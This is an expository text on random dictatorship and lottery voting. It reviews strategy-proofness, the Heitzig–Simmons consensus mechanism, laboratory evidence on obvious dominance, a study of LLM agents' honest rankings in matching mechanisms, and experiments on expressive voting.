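The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar took a more favourable view. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Amar (1984) proposed "lottery voting" for choosing representatives, as a response to the exclusion of minorities from political power. Officials would fill each district's seat by drawing one of its ballots. *Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1995) described the method again as a thought experiment.

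Lottery voting could produce a strange result in a single district, but the results would tend to average out across many. Suppose a party has 20% support in each of 100 districts, and another party has more support in every district. Under plurality rule, the smaller party would win no seats. Under lottery voting, it would win 20 seats on average, and usually between 12 and 28. Its chance of winning a majority would be practically zero.

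Amar's argument is a good reply to Gibbard when it comes to filling a large assembly, but it counts against drawing a ballot to make a single shared decision. Amar wrote that the method is workable only for choosing representatives, who then make the policy decisions. An eccentric representative has one vote among many and has to persuade colleagues, whereas an eccentric ballot in the bonus vote, if drawn, decides everyone's pay.

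A group that makes many decisions could reduce the role of luck by letting the results average out. If the nine workers held 100 separate draws on equally important matters, the P supporters could expect their group's favourite to win about 44 times, and probably between 34 and 54. Averaging wouldn't help with one very important decision, or with decisions that can't be reversed.

Averaging over many votes also doesn't recover what is lost by ignoring compromises. If the workers had the same preferences in all 100 votes, a P supporter would average about 0.62 per vote, compared with 0.80 if F were chosen every time. More votes make the average more predictable, so the loss from ignoring F becomes more certain.

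Another response is to use less chance. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) shows that a lottery over only two options can guarantee a better result in the metric model than any rule without chance. An organiser who mainly wants good decisions may therefore not need to give every voter's favourite a chance of winning. But an organiser who also wants honest ballots has fewer rules to choose from, because of Barbera's theorem about rules that use chance sparingly.

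### Using the draw to encourage agreement

In a 2012 article in *Social Choice and Welfare*, Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons proposed a different use for the random draw. Each voter names a possible consensus option and a fallback. If everybody names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the organiser draws one voter at random and carries out that voter's fallback.

This solves the nine workers' problem of keeping to an agreement. Suppose each of them names F as the consensus and their real favourite as the fallback. A P supporter who refuses to name F now brings back the full draw, instead of moving only a ninth of the probability to P, so that worker's expected utility falls from 0.80 to 0.62. Each of the other workers would also lose by refusing, so nobody has a reason to break the agreement, and the group gets F with certainty.

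The draw matters even though it doesn't take place. In an ordinary search for consensus, someone who prefers the status quo can keep it by blocking every proposal. Here, someone who blocks F gets a lottery over all the workers' favourites. The method also keeps the protection that proportional chances give minorities. A majority can't impose its favourite as the consensus, because the others can refuse and take their share of the draw.

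A worker's best choice of fallback is still their true favourite, by the same argument as under random dictatorship, because the fallbacks matter only if there is no consensus. But there is no dominant strategy for naming the consensus, since a P supporter should name F if the other eight name F, and P if the other eight name P. The workers therefore need to discuss the options or guess what the others will accept. A researcher can learn their favourites from the fallback answers, although these answers have little effect if everyone expects a consensus.

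Requiring everyone to agree becomes a serious weakness in a large group. A worker who supports P but values F at only 0.5 prefers the draw and will refuse the compromise. With 900 voters, one such person or one mistaken ballot would be enough to block it. Heitzig and Simmons suggested variants for larger groups and for partial agreement, and Heitzig returned to the subject in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020). A rule that accepts partial agreement must specify how much of the probability the people who agree may control. If they control only their own share, those who refuse can still benefit from the compromise while keeping their chance of a favourite, so voters are again tempted to hold out.

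## Do people recognise that honest reporting is best?

To see that honesty is a dominant strategy, each of the nine workers has to consider nine possible draws and notice that their own ballot matters in only one. Some won't reason this way, and may instead treat the draw like an ordinary election and give up on a favourite that seems to have little support. Economists have studied such mistakes mainly by letting people compete for prizes. In most of these experiments, a sizeable minority misreported even though it could only lose them money.

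### Dominant but not obviously dominant

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced obvious dominance to predict which dominant strategies people will recognise. Pycia and Troyan later used this condition to single out RSD. Honesty is obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of lying, compared from the point where the two first differ. The possible results depend on everything outside the person's control, including the draw and other people's choices.

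Suppose a worker who ranks the schemes P, F, T, from best to worst, fills in a ballot before the draw. An honest vote for P can still end in T if the organiser draws someone who wrote T, while a dishonest vote for F can end in P if the organiser draws someone who wrote P. So honesty, though dominant, is not obviously dominant. If the organiser instead draws the worker first and then asks for a choice, the worker is certain to get whichever scheme they name.

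| When the worker chooses | Worst result of naming P | Best result of naming F | Is honesty obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | T | P | No |
| After being drawn | P | F | Yes |

This is a deduction from Li's definition, since Li's own examples are auctions and the division of prizes. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) makes the same distinction for RSD in a model that includes voting.

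Drawing the voter early doesn't help if the organiser keeps the result secret. A worker who doesn't know whether they were drawn still has to allow for both cases, so they face the same comparison as with an ordinary ballot.

Li justified the definition by describing a person who knows which results could follow each action, but can't compare the results of two actions case by case. In the bonus vote, this person knows that any of the three schemes could win whichever name they write. They don't see that if writing P ends in T, because the organiser drew a T supporter, then writing F would have ended in T as well. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when such a person can recognise it as dominant.

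The same person couldn't tell random dictatorship from plurality rule. Under plurality rule, too, any scheme could win whichever one the worker names, but a worker whose favourite has no real chance may do better by naming another. So a worker who abandons their favourite under random dictatorship may be applying a sensible lesson from ordinary elections to a rule that only looks similar.

An organiser who only needs a decision can avoid the problem by drawing one worker and asking only that person. This version of the rule is the easiest to understand, but it is of little use to a researcher who wants honest answers from all nine workers, because the other eight would know that their answers had no effect.

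### Ranked lists and picking in turn

Li tested the theory at Ohio State University with groups of four people and four money prizes. Everyone could see what the prizes were worth, so Li knew how each person should rank them. Each person learned their priority score, a random number from 1 to 10 that set the order.

In some groups, each of the four people submitted a ranked list of the prizes. A computer went through the lists in order of priority and gave each person their highest-ranked prize still available. In other groups, people took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy in the first version, while picking the most valuable remaining prize is an obviously dominant strategy in the second. The instructions didn't mention dominant strategies or recommend how to play.

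In the original version, 144 people in 36 groups played ten rounds for prizes of up to $1.25. Half the groups used lists and half took turns. At a referee's suggestion, Li then ran a single-round version with 404 new people and prizes of up to $15.

| Version | List games that missed the dominant-strategy outcome | Picking games that missed it | Lists with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | 36% | 7% | 29% |
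| One round | 40% | 8% | 33% |

The first two columns count games, while the last counts individual lists. A game misses the dominant-strategy outcome if the prizes go to different people than they would have if everyone had played their dominant strategy. Many wrong lists don't change who gets which prize. For example, the last person in the order gets the remaining prize whatever they wrote. If a third of people made errors independently, about 80% of groups would contain at least one wrong list, but only 40% of the one-round list games missed the dominant-strategy outcome.

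In the one-round version, where the values of any two prizes differed by at least $3, people who submitted wrong lists lost an average of $2.30. Practice may have helped a little. Over the ten rounds, the share of list games that missed the outcome fell from 43% in the first half to 29% in the second, but the drop could be due to chance. Li also cites a similar experiment with lists by Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin, in which 37% of games missed the outcome.

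An honest list is best whatever the others submit, so these errors are hard to explain by wrong guesses about what others would do. They suggest that people misunderstood the rule itself. Li found the same pattern in auctions. Honest bidding was a dominant strategy in both the rising-price and the sealed-bid auctions, but the rising-price auctions were 31 percentage points more likely to end within $2 of the predicted price.

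Li's experiment is good evidence that people can miss a dominant strategy even when the stakes are clear and the rule is short. Unlike voters, the participants knew their priority scores before they ranked the prizes. Someone with a score of 10 could be fairly sure of choosing early, whereas a voter filling in a ballot does not know whether the organiser will draw it.

### Does obvious dominance explain the difference?

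In *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, Schmelzer (2018) ran an experiment that was closer to a ballot because participants didn't know their place in the order. The 228 participants in Berlin were in groups of four, and each could earn €10, €7, €4 or €1 depending on which item they received. Everyone in a group had the same favourite item.

Some groups used RSD with ranked lists. Others used top trading cycles, in which people start with random endowments and a computer carries out the trades their lists imply. Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez proved that this method is equivalent to RSD. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy under both methods, but not an obviously dominant one under either. Yet 86% of participants submitted honest lists under RSD, compared with 53% under top trading cycles.

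Li's theory can't explain this gap. A simpler explanation is that RSD is easier to follow. Under top trading cycles, 26 of the 43 people who submitted wrong lists put their second choice first, perhaps because they thought it would be easier to trade for. Only three of the ten wrong lists under RSD had this error. This is encouraging for random dictatorship, which is even easier to describe.

Schmelzer also questioned Li's comparison between lists and picking. A list of four items gives people several chances to make a mistake, while picking in turn involves only one choice. To make the formats more comparable, Schmelzer asked a third group of participants to choose from sets of four, three, two and one items without knowing which choice would count. In the choice that counted, 95% picked the best item. But only 78% did so in all four choices, which was no better than the result for lists.

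So part of the gap Li found may come from the number of decisions rather than from obvious dominance. But Schmelzer's method also has a weakness, because people must choose from four possible sets at once. This is harder than choosing from one real set, and honesty remains obviously dominant only if they consider each set separately.

Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, found that people were most often honest when honesty was obviously dominant, but obvious dominance does not fully explain their results. In one of their games, the obviously dominant move was sometimes to take an item and sometimes to pass and wait for a better one. People made the right move 93% of the time when they only had to take what they wanted, but 56% of the time when they had to pass, which requires foreseeing what the game will offer later.

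Bó and Hakimov also tested a format in which people pick an item but may lose it to someone else and have to pick again. Under serial dictatorship, people were no more honest in this format than with ranked lists. A ballot under random dictatorship is similar, since the voter names one option, which may not win. The finding suggests that asking for a single choice isn't enough to make it easy to see that honesty is best, and that knowing their choice is final also helps people.

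The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024). They asked 160 people, in pairs, to divide 20 units. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the further their share was from it. If one person wanted 5 and the other 17, the rule would give them 5 and 15. If both wanted more than 10, or both wanted less, each would get 10.

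Brown and colleagues compared several ways of reaching these divisions.

| Format | How often pairs reached the intended division |
|---|---|
| Both people state their ideal amounts at the same time | 48.7% |
| A step-by-step procedure in which honesty is obviously dominant | 43.8% |
| One person states an amount, and the other sees it before answering | 53.9% |
| Both can revise their amounts while seeing each other's current choices | 73.6% |

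The step-by-step procedure did no better than asking people directly for their ideal amounts. People usually made the right move at each step, but they had to do so several times, and one error could spoil the result. When asked directly, they often reached the intended division even with dishonest answers. Showing people what their answers would lead to helped far more than making honesty obviously dominant.

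This result is a reason not to treat obvious dominance as a guarantee. It is weaker evidence against drawing a voter first and then asking only that voter to choose, because they make one decision and get exactly what they name. Brown and colleagues say that rules in which one person dictates the outcome are too easy to be an ideal test of the theory.

### When a false ranking is not a mistake

All these experiments paid participants money, so the researchers knew which result each person ought to want. *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (Kloosterman and Troyan, 2023) used real goods instead. Participants stated how much they would pay for various items, then ranked five of them: a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a pack of pens. After receiving one of the five, they stated its value again.

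Only about 40% of the rankings under RSD matched the values participants had stated earlier. In Li's experiment, 71% of lists were correct in the ten-round version and 67% in the one-round version. Kloosterman and Troyan give Li's rate as about 60%, but this matches the share of games that reached the dominant-strategy outcome, not the share of correct lists. The difference between the two experiments is therefore larger than they suggest.

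One possible explanation is that people like an item more if they ranked it highly. Suppose someone values the backpack at $30 and the bottle at $28, and gets an extra $3 of value from receiving whatever they ranked first. They expect the bottle to be available when their turn comes, but think there is only a one in five chance that the backpack will be. If they rank the backpack first, their expected value is 0.2 × $33 + 0.8 × $28 = $29. If they rank the bottle first, it is $28 + $3 = $31. Their false ranking is a sensible choice because they care about getting their first-ranked item as well as about the item itself.

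The values people stated after RSD fit this idea. On average, participants valued an item $2.87 more than before if they had ranked it first, and $0.69 less if they had ranked it last. The evidence was weaker under the Boston mechanism, which gives each item to someone who ranked it first if possible. There, the average increase for a first choice was about $0.60.

Participants were no more honest under RSD than under the Boston mechanism, where people can gain by lying. If they had been responding to the incentives, they should have ranked the items more honestly under RSD. Kloosterman and Troyan caution that the goods they used could explain the lack of difference. Some participants may also have been unsure what the items were worth to them, so a mismatch between their rankings and stated values doesn't show that they tried to manipulate the result.

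A similar taste could affect a vote. Suppose one of the two workers who rank the schemes F, P, T enjoys having voted for the winner. Writing P instead of F raises this worker's chance of naming the winning scheme from 2/9 to 5/9. The lie lowers expected utility by the usual 0.022, so the worker gains by lying if having named the winner is worth more than about 0.07 to them. An experiment with backpacks and mugs can't show how many voters feel this way.

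### From a ranked list to a single name

Error rates for lists overstate the problem for random dictatorship in one respect. A list counts as wrong if any two items are out of order, but under random dictatorship only the first choice matters, so a voter who swaps their third and fourth choices doesn't affect the result.

In Li's results, the most common error was to swap the top two prizes and leave the others in order. This accounted for 18% of the wrong lists in the ten-round version, or about 5% of all lists, and 30% of the wrong lists in the one-round version, or about 10% of all lists. These shares of all lists are a minimum for how often people put the wrong prize first, because other wrong lists may have done so too.

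Schmelzer's experiment is a closer comparison because participants made one of their four choices from the full set of items, as voters choose from all the options. The reported errors imply that five to seven of the 64 participants (8% to 11%) chose the wrong item from the full set. A reasonable guess is that about one person in ten would fail to name their favourite, although the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

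Errors at this rate could still distort a researcher's results by making a compromise look more popular than it is, because people who misreport often name their second choice. Suppose 900 workers have preferences in the same proportions as the original nine, and one in ten names their second choice. The flat bonus, the compromise that most of them rank second, would get 250 votes instead of 200, raising its share from 22% to 28%. The piece rate would fall from 400 votes to 380 and the top prize from 300 to 270, so the order would stay the same.

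We might expect fewer errors in a vote than when people rank prizes. Someone ranking prizes may worry that another person will take the best one, and so put a less popular prize first to secure it. This is an understandable mistake under RSD. In a vote, only the person drawn chooses, and they get whatever they named, so nobody can take a voter's favourite before their turn.

Other differences could make false votes more common. People bring habits from elections, where voting for an option with no chance of winning can waste a vote. A ballot is also much less likely to affect the result than a list of prizes, so voters may give it less thought.

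Voters may also name another option out of concern for the group. In Li's prize games, the four people together received the same total whatever they did, so a false list couldn't make the group richer. In the bonus vote, a P supporter who writes F makes the three T supporters better off at a small personal cost. Someone who does this may fully understand the rule. The prize experiments are therefore better evidence of how often people misunderstand RSD than of how often they would vote for something other than their favourite.

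### What language models do

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave similar tasks to two large language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models acted for job seekers, students or parents, and submitted rankings of companies, high schools or nurseries. Each was given everyone's preferences and the matching procedure.

Under RSD, 99% to 100% of the models' rankings were honest. The rate was lower under top trading cycles, where Gemini was usually honest 70% to 90% of the time, even though honesty is also a dominant strategy there. Schmelzer's human participants were also more often honest under RSD.

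The instructions described each procedure without naming it or mentioning dominant strategies, but both sometimes appeared in the models' reasoning. The models may therefore have drawn on training data about a well-known rule instead of working out the best response. Hoshino and colleagues contrast the results for RSD with human rates of 40% to 60%, but only as a rough reference because the instructions differed. The 60% is again the figure attributed to Li. The study shows that software can follow RSD's incentives almost perfectly when RSD is used to assign places, but it provides little evidence about whether people filling in ballots would do the same.

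### Testing the incentives directly

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, distinguish indirect from direct tests of whether a rule encourages honesty in practice. An indirect test, like the experiments above, measures what people do under the rule. If they misreport, we may not know whether they misunderstood the incentives or understood them and wanted something else. A direct test examines how people respond to the incentives themselves.

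Their main example is the binarized scoring rule, a common method for getting people to report how likely they think something is. The rule turns each answer into a chance of winning a prize, and that chance is highest if the answer is honest. In the usual version, someone who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening has an 84% chance of winning if they report 20%, and an 83% chance if they report 30%. Like a false vote in a group of nine, a lie always leaves the person slightly worse off on average.

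Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) ran two direct tests of this rule. In the first, people became less honest when they learned how the incentives worked. In the second, people weren't asked about their beliefs and instead chose among the rewards that different answers would have produced. Most didn't choose the reward that is best according to the theory. Their earlier working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, reported that more than 40% of answers were wrong when people had clear information about the incentives, and that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

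These results don't carry over directly to random dictatorship, because the scoring rule uses a formula that few people can work out in their heads, whereas random dictatorship carries out the choice of whoever the organiser draws. But they show that proving honesty is best, even with a full explanation of the incentives, can't replace testing how people respond. Many people will answer honestly out of habit if nobody mentions incentives, and learning about the rule may prompt some of them to look for an advantage that isn't there.

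Researchers could apply both tests to voting by paying participants a known amount for each outcome, explaining the draw to only half of them, and checking which half more often named the option that paid them most. If the informed half did so less often, the explanation would be making votes less honest.

The second test could leave out the ballot and offer workers the lotteries directly. A worker who ranks the schemes P, F, T would choose between a lottery that gives them chances of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9 and one that gives each scheme a 3/9 chance. When everyone else is honest, writing P produces the first lottery and writing F produces the second. If workers chose the first lottery but then wrote F on their ballots, they probably misunderstood the rule, and a better explanation might help. If they chose equal chances, a better explanation wouldn't make them vote for P, because writing F gives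 them the lottery they want.

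## Does a small chance of deciding change how people vote?

Some voters understand the draw and still name something other than their favourite, because casting a particular vote gives them satisfaction whatever the outcome. Economists call this an expressive motive. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, repeat a well-known comparison with sports fans, who cheer to show their loyalty and not because they think cheering will win the match.

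Such motives can easily influence votes under random dictatorship when the group is large, because each voter has only a 1/n chance of deciding. Several experimenters have also used the rule to study these motives because it lets them set that chance exactly, whereas under majority rule it depends on how everyone else votes. So some of the evidence on these motives bears more directly on random dictatorship than the prize experiments do.

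### How a small motive can outweigh a large one

Suppose a worker would be $5 (D) better off under the piece rate (P) than under the flat bonus (F), but feels that voting for F is the decent thing to do, and that feeling is worth 10 cents (d) to them. Writing F costs the worker D only if the organiser draws their ballot, so the average cost is D/n, which is the earlier formula (u1 − u2)/n in dollars. The worker gets d whichever ballot is drawn. Writing F is therefore the better choice when d is greater than D/n, which means when n is greater than D/d, or 50 in this example.

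| Number of voters | Average cost of writing F | Satisfaction from writing F | Better vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 55.6 cents | 10 cents | P |
| 50 | 10 cents | 10 cents | Either |
| 100 | 5 cents | 10 cents | F |
| 900 | 0.6 cents | 10 cents | F |

If the organiser asks three questions, then draws one question and one voter at random, each answer is only a third as likely to count. The switch then comes at 17 voters.

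Economists call this the low-cost theory of expressive voting. Its best-known illustration is a 1971 thought experiment by the economist Gordon Tullock. A person who would never give $100 to charity may still vote for a tax that takes $100 from everybody and donates it, because their vote is so unlikely to decide the outcome. A majority might then pass the tax even though none of them would have given the money alone.

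The same thing could happen under random dictatorship. If all 100 voters in a group have the preferences in the example, they all write F, and F is certain to win. Each loses $5 to gain 10 cents. Random dictatorship is ex post efficient only if the ballots show which outcomes people prefer, and these ballots do not.

### Is an expressive vote dishonest?

A vote for the fairer option isn't necessarily expressive. A worker who is willing to give up $5 so that their colleagues are better paid should write F however many people vote, because a smaller chance of deciding reduces the expected benefit to the colleagues and the expected cost to the worker in the same proportion.

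Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, put both motives into one model. A voter gains x in money if one option wins and values a win for the other, fairer option at δ. The voter also gets d from voting for the fairer option, whichever option wins. If p is the chance of deciding, the voter supports the fairer option when d is at least p(x − δ). With x at $5, δ at $3 and d at 10 cents, the voter switches to the fairer option once the group reaches 20 voters, compared with 50 if δ were zero. If δ is more than $5, the voter supports the fairer option in a group of any size. Experimenters therefore can't identify an expressive motive just by counting generous votes. They have to test whether people vote differently when their chance of deciding changes.

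Whether the expressive vote is dishonest depends on what the ballot is supposed to report. If an honest ballot names the option the voter would choose if they alone decided, then the worker in the example votes dishonestly by writing F. This doesn't contradict the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy, because the proof assumes that voters care only about the outcome. But the worker could reply that they also care about how they vote, and that F is what they most want to write.

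The first definition seems more useful to an organiser who intends to act on the ballots. Under the second, the same worker honestly reports P in a group of nine and F in a group of 900, although nothing about their pay has changed. A researcher who wants to know which scheme people think is fair may learn more from the expressive ballot, but the answer would still depend on the size of the group, which has nothing to do with fairness.

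### Evidence that the chance matters

Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) reported the clearest support for the theory in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*. Each group in their experiment chose between two ways of paying its members. The "ethical" option gave the group a higher total and shared it more equally, while the selfish option paid more to the "active" members, who were the only ones allowed to vote. Active members could vote for either option or abstain, and voting cost them a small amount. The organisers drew one active voter to decide for the whole group, so the rule was random dictatorship with some members left out of the draw.

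The 104 participants were in groups of 4 to 24, and an active voter's chance of deciding ranged from 9% to 100%. As that chance rose, selfish votes became more common and ethical votes less common, though Tyran and Wagner note that ethical votes fell less steeply than selfish votes rose.

The difference comes from turnout, because participants could also abstain. If selfish votes rise by more than ethical votes fall, some of the extra selfish votes must come from people who would otherwise have abstained.

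The model predicts something like this when voting has a cost. Suppose voting costs 10 cents, the selfish option is worth $5 to the voter, and a coin toss settles the matter if the person drawn has abstained. Compared with abstaining, a selfish vote raises the chance of the selfish outcome by half the chance of deciding. That is worth 10 cents only if the chance of deciding is above 4%, which means fewer than 25 voters. Someone who gets 15 cents of satisfaction from an ethical vote gains 5 cents after paying to vote. This covers the average loss of money only if the chance of deciding is below 2%, which means more than 50 voters. This person therefore votes selfishly in groups smaller than 25, abstains in groups between 25 and 50, and votes ethically in larger groups. Someone with no expressive motive also votes selfishly in groups smaller than 25, but abstains in all groups larger than that.

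So the ethical option's share of the votes can rise in large groups even if nobody switches to it. This wouldn't happen in the bonus vote, because all nine workers hand in a ballot. The experiment can't show how many of the people who abstained would have voted ethically if voting had been free. Tyran and Wagner report that the ethical option got fewer than half of the votes cast, even though abstentions raised its share.

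### Evidence that it doesn't

Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) found no effect in *Voters, Dictators, and Peons*. They put 459 people into groups of nine and gave each person $5, $10 or $15. Each group would either keep these amounts or share the money equally. Some groups decided by majority vote. In the others, one person, the "dictator", decided for the group, and the rest, the "peons", said what they would choose as dictator, though their answers didn't count.

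The low-cost theory predicts that people with more money will oppose sharing most strongly when they know they are deciding. When their vote probably doesn't matter, their political ideals should count for more and their money for less. But money had no more influence on dictators than on the other participants. Views about redistribution helped predict how people voted, but the influence of these views didn't change detectably with the chance of deciding.

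This result is serious evidence against the theory, but comparing dictators with voters is a weaker test than it looks. If the other eight people in a group each vote at random, the ninth has a 27% chance of breaking a tie. Someone who would lose $5 by sharing therefore gives up $1.37 on average by voting to share. A dollar's worth of satisfaction from voting that way would not change that person's vote, so the comparison could only detect people with very strong expressive motives.

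The peons provide a sharper comparison, because voting for sharing cost them nothing. But Kamenica and Egan Brad had asked them what they would do if they were the dictator, and the peons may have answered as if they were. The researchers acknowledged this objection and reported that their conclusions held without the peons, though leaving them out leaves only the weaker comparison.

Shayo and Harel (2012) tested a much wider range of chances in a 360-person experiment, which Tyran and Wagner describe in detail. Groups of six voted on how to divide $50 among four of their members. As under random dictatorship, one randomly drawn ballot decided the division, but the members had unequal chances of being drawn. The four with money at stake each had a chance of between 0.01% and 24%. Of these members, 29% voted for an equal division when their chance was 24%, and 40% did when it was 0.01%. The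 difference was only weakly significant.

An 11-point change is small for such a large drop in the chance of deciding. At 0.01%, even giving up the entire $50 would cost a voter half a cent on average, so anyone with the slightest expressive motive for equality should have voted for it. The two members with no money at stake suggest that this motive was common, since between 75% and 100% of them chose the equal division at every chance of deciding. If the low-cost theory fully explained the votes, the other four should have voted almost the same way once they had practically nothing to lose, but most of them still didn't vote for equality.

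### Votes on giving to charity

In the oldest experiments, people decided whether to give money away. John Carter and Stephen Guerette (1992) had each participant decide whether to donate part of $2, with either a high or a low probability that the decision would be binding. They found no clear sign that people were more generous when the decision was less likely to count. Nobody else's money was involved, so this was an individual choice under risk and not really a vote.

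Alastair Fischer (1996) asked a class of 82 students to make choices under eight rules. Under each rule, one student drawn at random would receive 200 Australian dollars, and the rule determined whether that student kept the money or a charity got it. One rule used the drawn student's own earlier choice, and another used a majority vote of the class.

Kamenica and Egan Brad criticised Fischer for treating a student's chance of deciding under the first rule as 1. The students chose before the draw, when the chance was only 1/82, or 1.2%. Fischer put the chance under the majority vote at about 1%, which is nearly the same, and Tyran and Wagner conclude that the low-cost theory can't explain any difference between the two rules.

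The correction is right about the chance of deciding, but the average cost of a generous vote still seems to differ between the rules. Under the first rule, a vote for the charity cost the student $200 with probability 1/82, or $2.44 on average. Under the majority vote, a student lost money only if their vote was decisive and the organiser also drew their name, so the average cost was about 2 cents. The low-cost theory would therefore still predict more votes for the charity under majority rule.

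Of the 82 students, 62 made the same choice under all eight rules. Tyran and Wagner compared the rules that gave students some influence with the one that gave them none, and reported a significant difference only among the other 20 students.

Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) gave 220 people about $10 each and had them vote on whether to donate it. If the proposal passed, everyone had to donate in one version, but only those who had voted for it had to in the other. A person who expected the proposal to pass could therefore vote for it at no extra cost in the first version, but would lose their $10 if they voted for it in the second. Tyran also asked people how they expected the others to vote, and varied the share of votes needed to pass the proposal from 1% to 99%.

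The results didn't fit the low-cost theory. People were more likely to approve the donation when they expected more of the others to approve it. Tyran interpreted this as bandwagon voting, or voting to be on the winning side, but generous people may also assume that others are generous. A bandwagon motive would also be expressive and could affect votes under a random ballot, but it wouldn't necessarily grow stronger as the chance of deciding fell.

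Tyran and Wagner counted two studies that clearly support the low-cost theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. This count is at best a rough guide, because specialists classify the same experiments differently. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin list Fischer's study as supporting the theory and describe the results of Carter and Guerette and of Tyran as weak support.

### Newer tests

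*Counting on My Vote Not Counting* (Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, 2020) reports a committee experiment that found the effect Tyran had looked for. The paper models a committee deciding on a proposal that some members consider ethical. Members get satisfaction from voting for it, and everyone pays if it passes. The laboratory experiment, which presented the proposal as a donation to charity, supported the prediction that larger committees and stricter voting rules increase the share of votes in favour.

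A stricter voting rule can greatly reduce a member's chance of deciding the outcome. In a committee of nine, if eight members are each equally likely to vote either way, the ninth decides a majority vote 27% of the time. If the proposal needs everyone's approval, the ninth decides it only when the other eight all approve, which happens 0.4% of the time. When approval must be unanimous, a member can therefore vote for the donation and feel fairly sure that someone else will block it.

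Wiese and Jong-A-Pin varied the size of the electorate in a majority vote between an equal division of income and an unequal one with a higher total. They argued that earlier experiments wrongly assumed that everyone agrees on which option is moral, since right-wing voters may think it right to choose the higher total. People without clear political preferences abstained more often, especially in large electorates, which again suggests that turnout matters. Among those who voted, left-wing participants supported their preferred option at least as often in larger electorates, which the researchers classified as expressive voting. They found no such pattern among right-wing participants. Steady support is rather weak evidence of an expressive motive, because people who care about the outcome for others would behave the same way.

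The largest of the newer experiments found no effect of group size on votes. Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, recruited 1,600 people online and put them in groups of 4 or 200. Half of each group would be rich, with $3.50, and half would be poor, with 10 cents. Participants said how they would vote if they turned out to be rich. If at least half of the rich voted for a transfer, every rich person would pay 80 cents, $1 or $1.20, and every poor person would receive $1.

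The main analysis covered the 1,307 people who passed the comprehension questions and answered consistently. Members of the small groups cast 50.9% of their votes for the transfer, compared with 48.9% in the large groups. The estimates make a rise of more than about 3.5 percentage points in the large groups unlikely. A vote is much less likely to be decisive in a group of 200, so Mollerstrom and colleagues argue that this result counts against the idea that people vote generously because doing so is unlikely to cost them money.

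Their argument has a gap, because a vote for the transfer was cheap in both groups. If the others were equally likely to vote either way, a rich person had about a 50% chance of deciding the outcome in a group of 4 and about an 8% chance in a group of 200. But each participant had only a 50% chance of being rich, and the organisers would carry out only one of ten decisions. A vote for a $1 transfer therefore cost 2.5 cents on average in the small group and 0.4 cents in the large one. Someone who got 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from voting generously would do so in both. Only people whose satisfaction was worth between 0.4 and 2.5 cents would vote differently, and there may not be many of them.

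Expressive votes need not be generous. In *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, Robbett and Matthews (2018) asked American Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics. Some voted on the answers as members of a group, while others answered individually. The voters gave more partisan answers. Many of them seem to have voted for answers they didn't believe, to support their side. In an article for Nieman Lab (2020), Robbett and Matthews wrote that questions about Covid-19 may be an exception.

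These results show that a ballot can misrepresent a voter's beliefs as well as their tastes. They apply best to votes in which people identify strongly with one of the options. If the nine workers' union had campaigned for the flat bonus, for example, its members might enjoy voting for F much as partisans enjoy voting for their party's version of the facts. The experiment compared voting in a group with deciding alone, so it doesn't show how large a group has to be before people start voting this way.

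### When a small chance makes people less moral

A lower chance of deciding can also lead to more selfish choices. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, let people choose between receiving money and sparing the life of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others were in groups of eight, where all eight mice would die if anyone chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups.

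The same model can explain both this result and that of Feddersen and colleagues, although the two seem opposite. In a vote on sharing money, the satisfaction of voting well is certain, and the financial loss depends on the draw. In the mouse experiment, the payment is certain, and the moral benefit depends on what the others do. If each of the other seven people has a one in two chance of choosing the money, an eighth person who refuses it has a 1/128 chance of saving the eight mice. That person saves a sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. In both experiments, a small chance of deciding makes people favour whatever they are sure to get from their own choice.

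Maaser and Stratmann, in *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees*, apply similar reasoning to committees whose members have unequal influence. In their model, the more influential members tend to support an immoral choice, and the less influential ones free-ride by leaving others to vote for it.

Under random dictatorship, the outcome follows the one ballot drawn, so a vote affects both the voter's money and other people only if that ballot is drawn. The mouse experiment is a better guide to cases where people are rewarded for voting a certain way. If a manager gave a voucher to everyone who voted for the top prize, those voters would be certain to get the voucher but unlikely to affect their colleagues, much as participants in the experiment were certain to be paid but unlikely to affect the mice.

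### Why the results might differ

Many people may vote as if their own ballot were sure to count. A worker may think "if they draw my name, I want P" and never multiply the $5 by 1/9 or 1/900. These workers would respond to D and d as if n were 1, so the size of the group wouldn't change their votes. Baillon and colleagues found that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants treated choices separately in this way, but those participants were choosing only for themselves.

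The results on price in the experiment by Mollerstrom and colleagues fit this explanation. Averaged over all types of decision, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to help the poor when it cost them 80 cents than when it cost $1.20. In a vote in a group of 200, that 40-cent difference is worth less than a fifth of a cent after adjusting for the chance that the vote matters. People who made this adjustment would have little financial reason to respond to the price. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because they may still have wanted to express support only for transfers that gave the poor more than they took from the rich.

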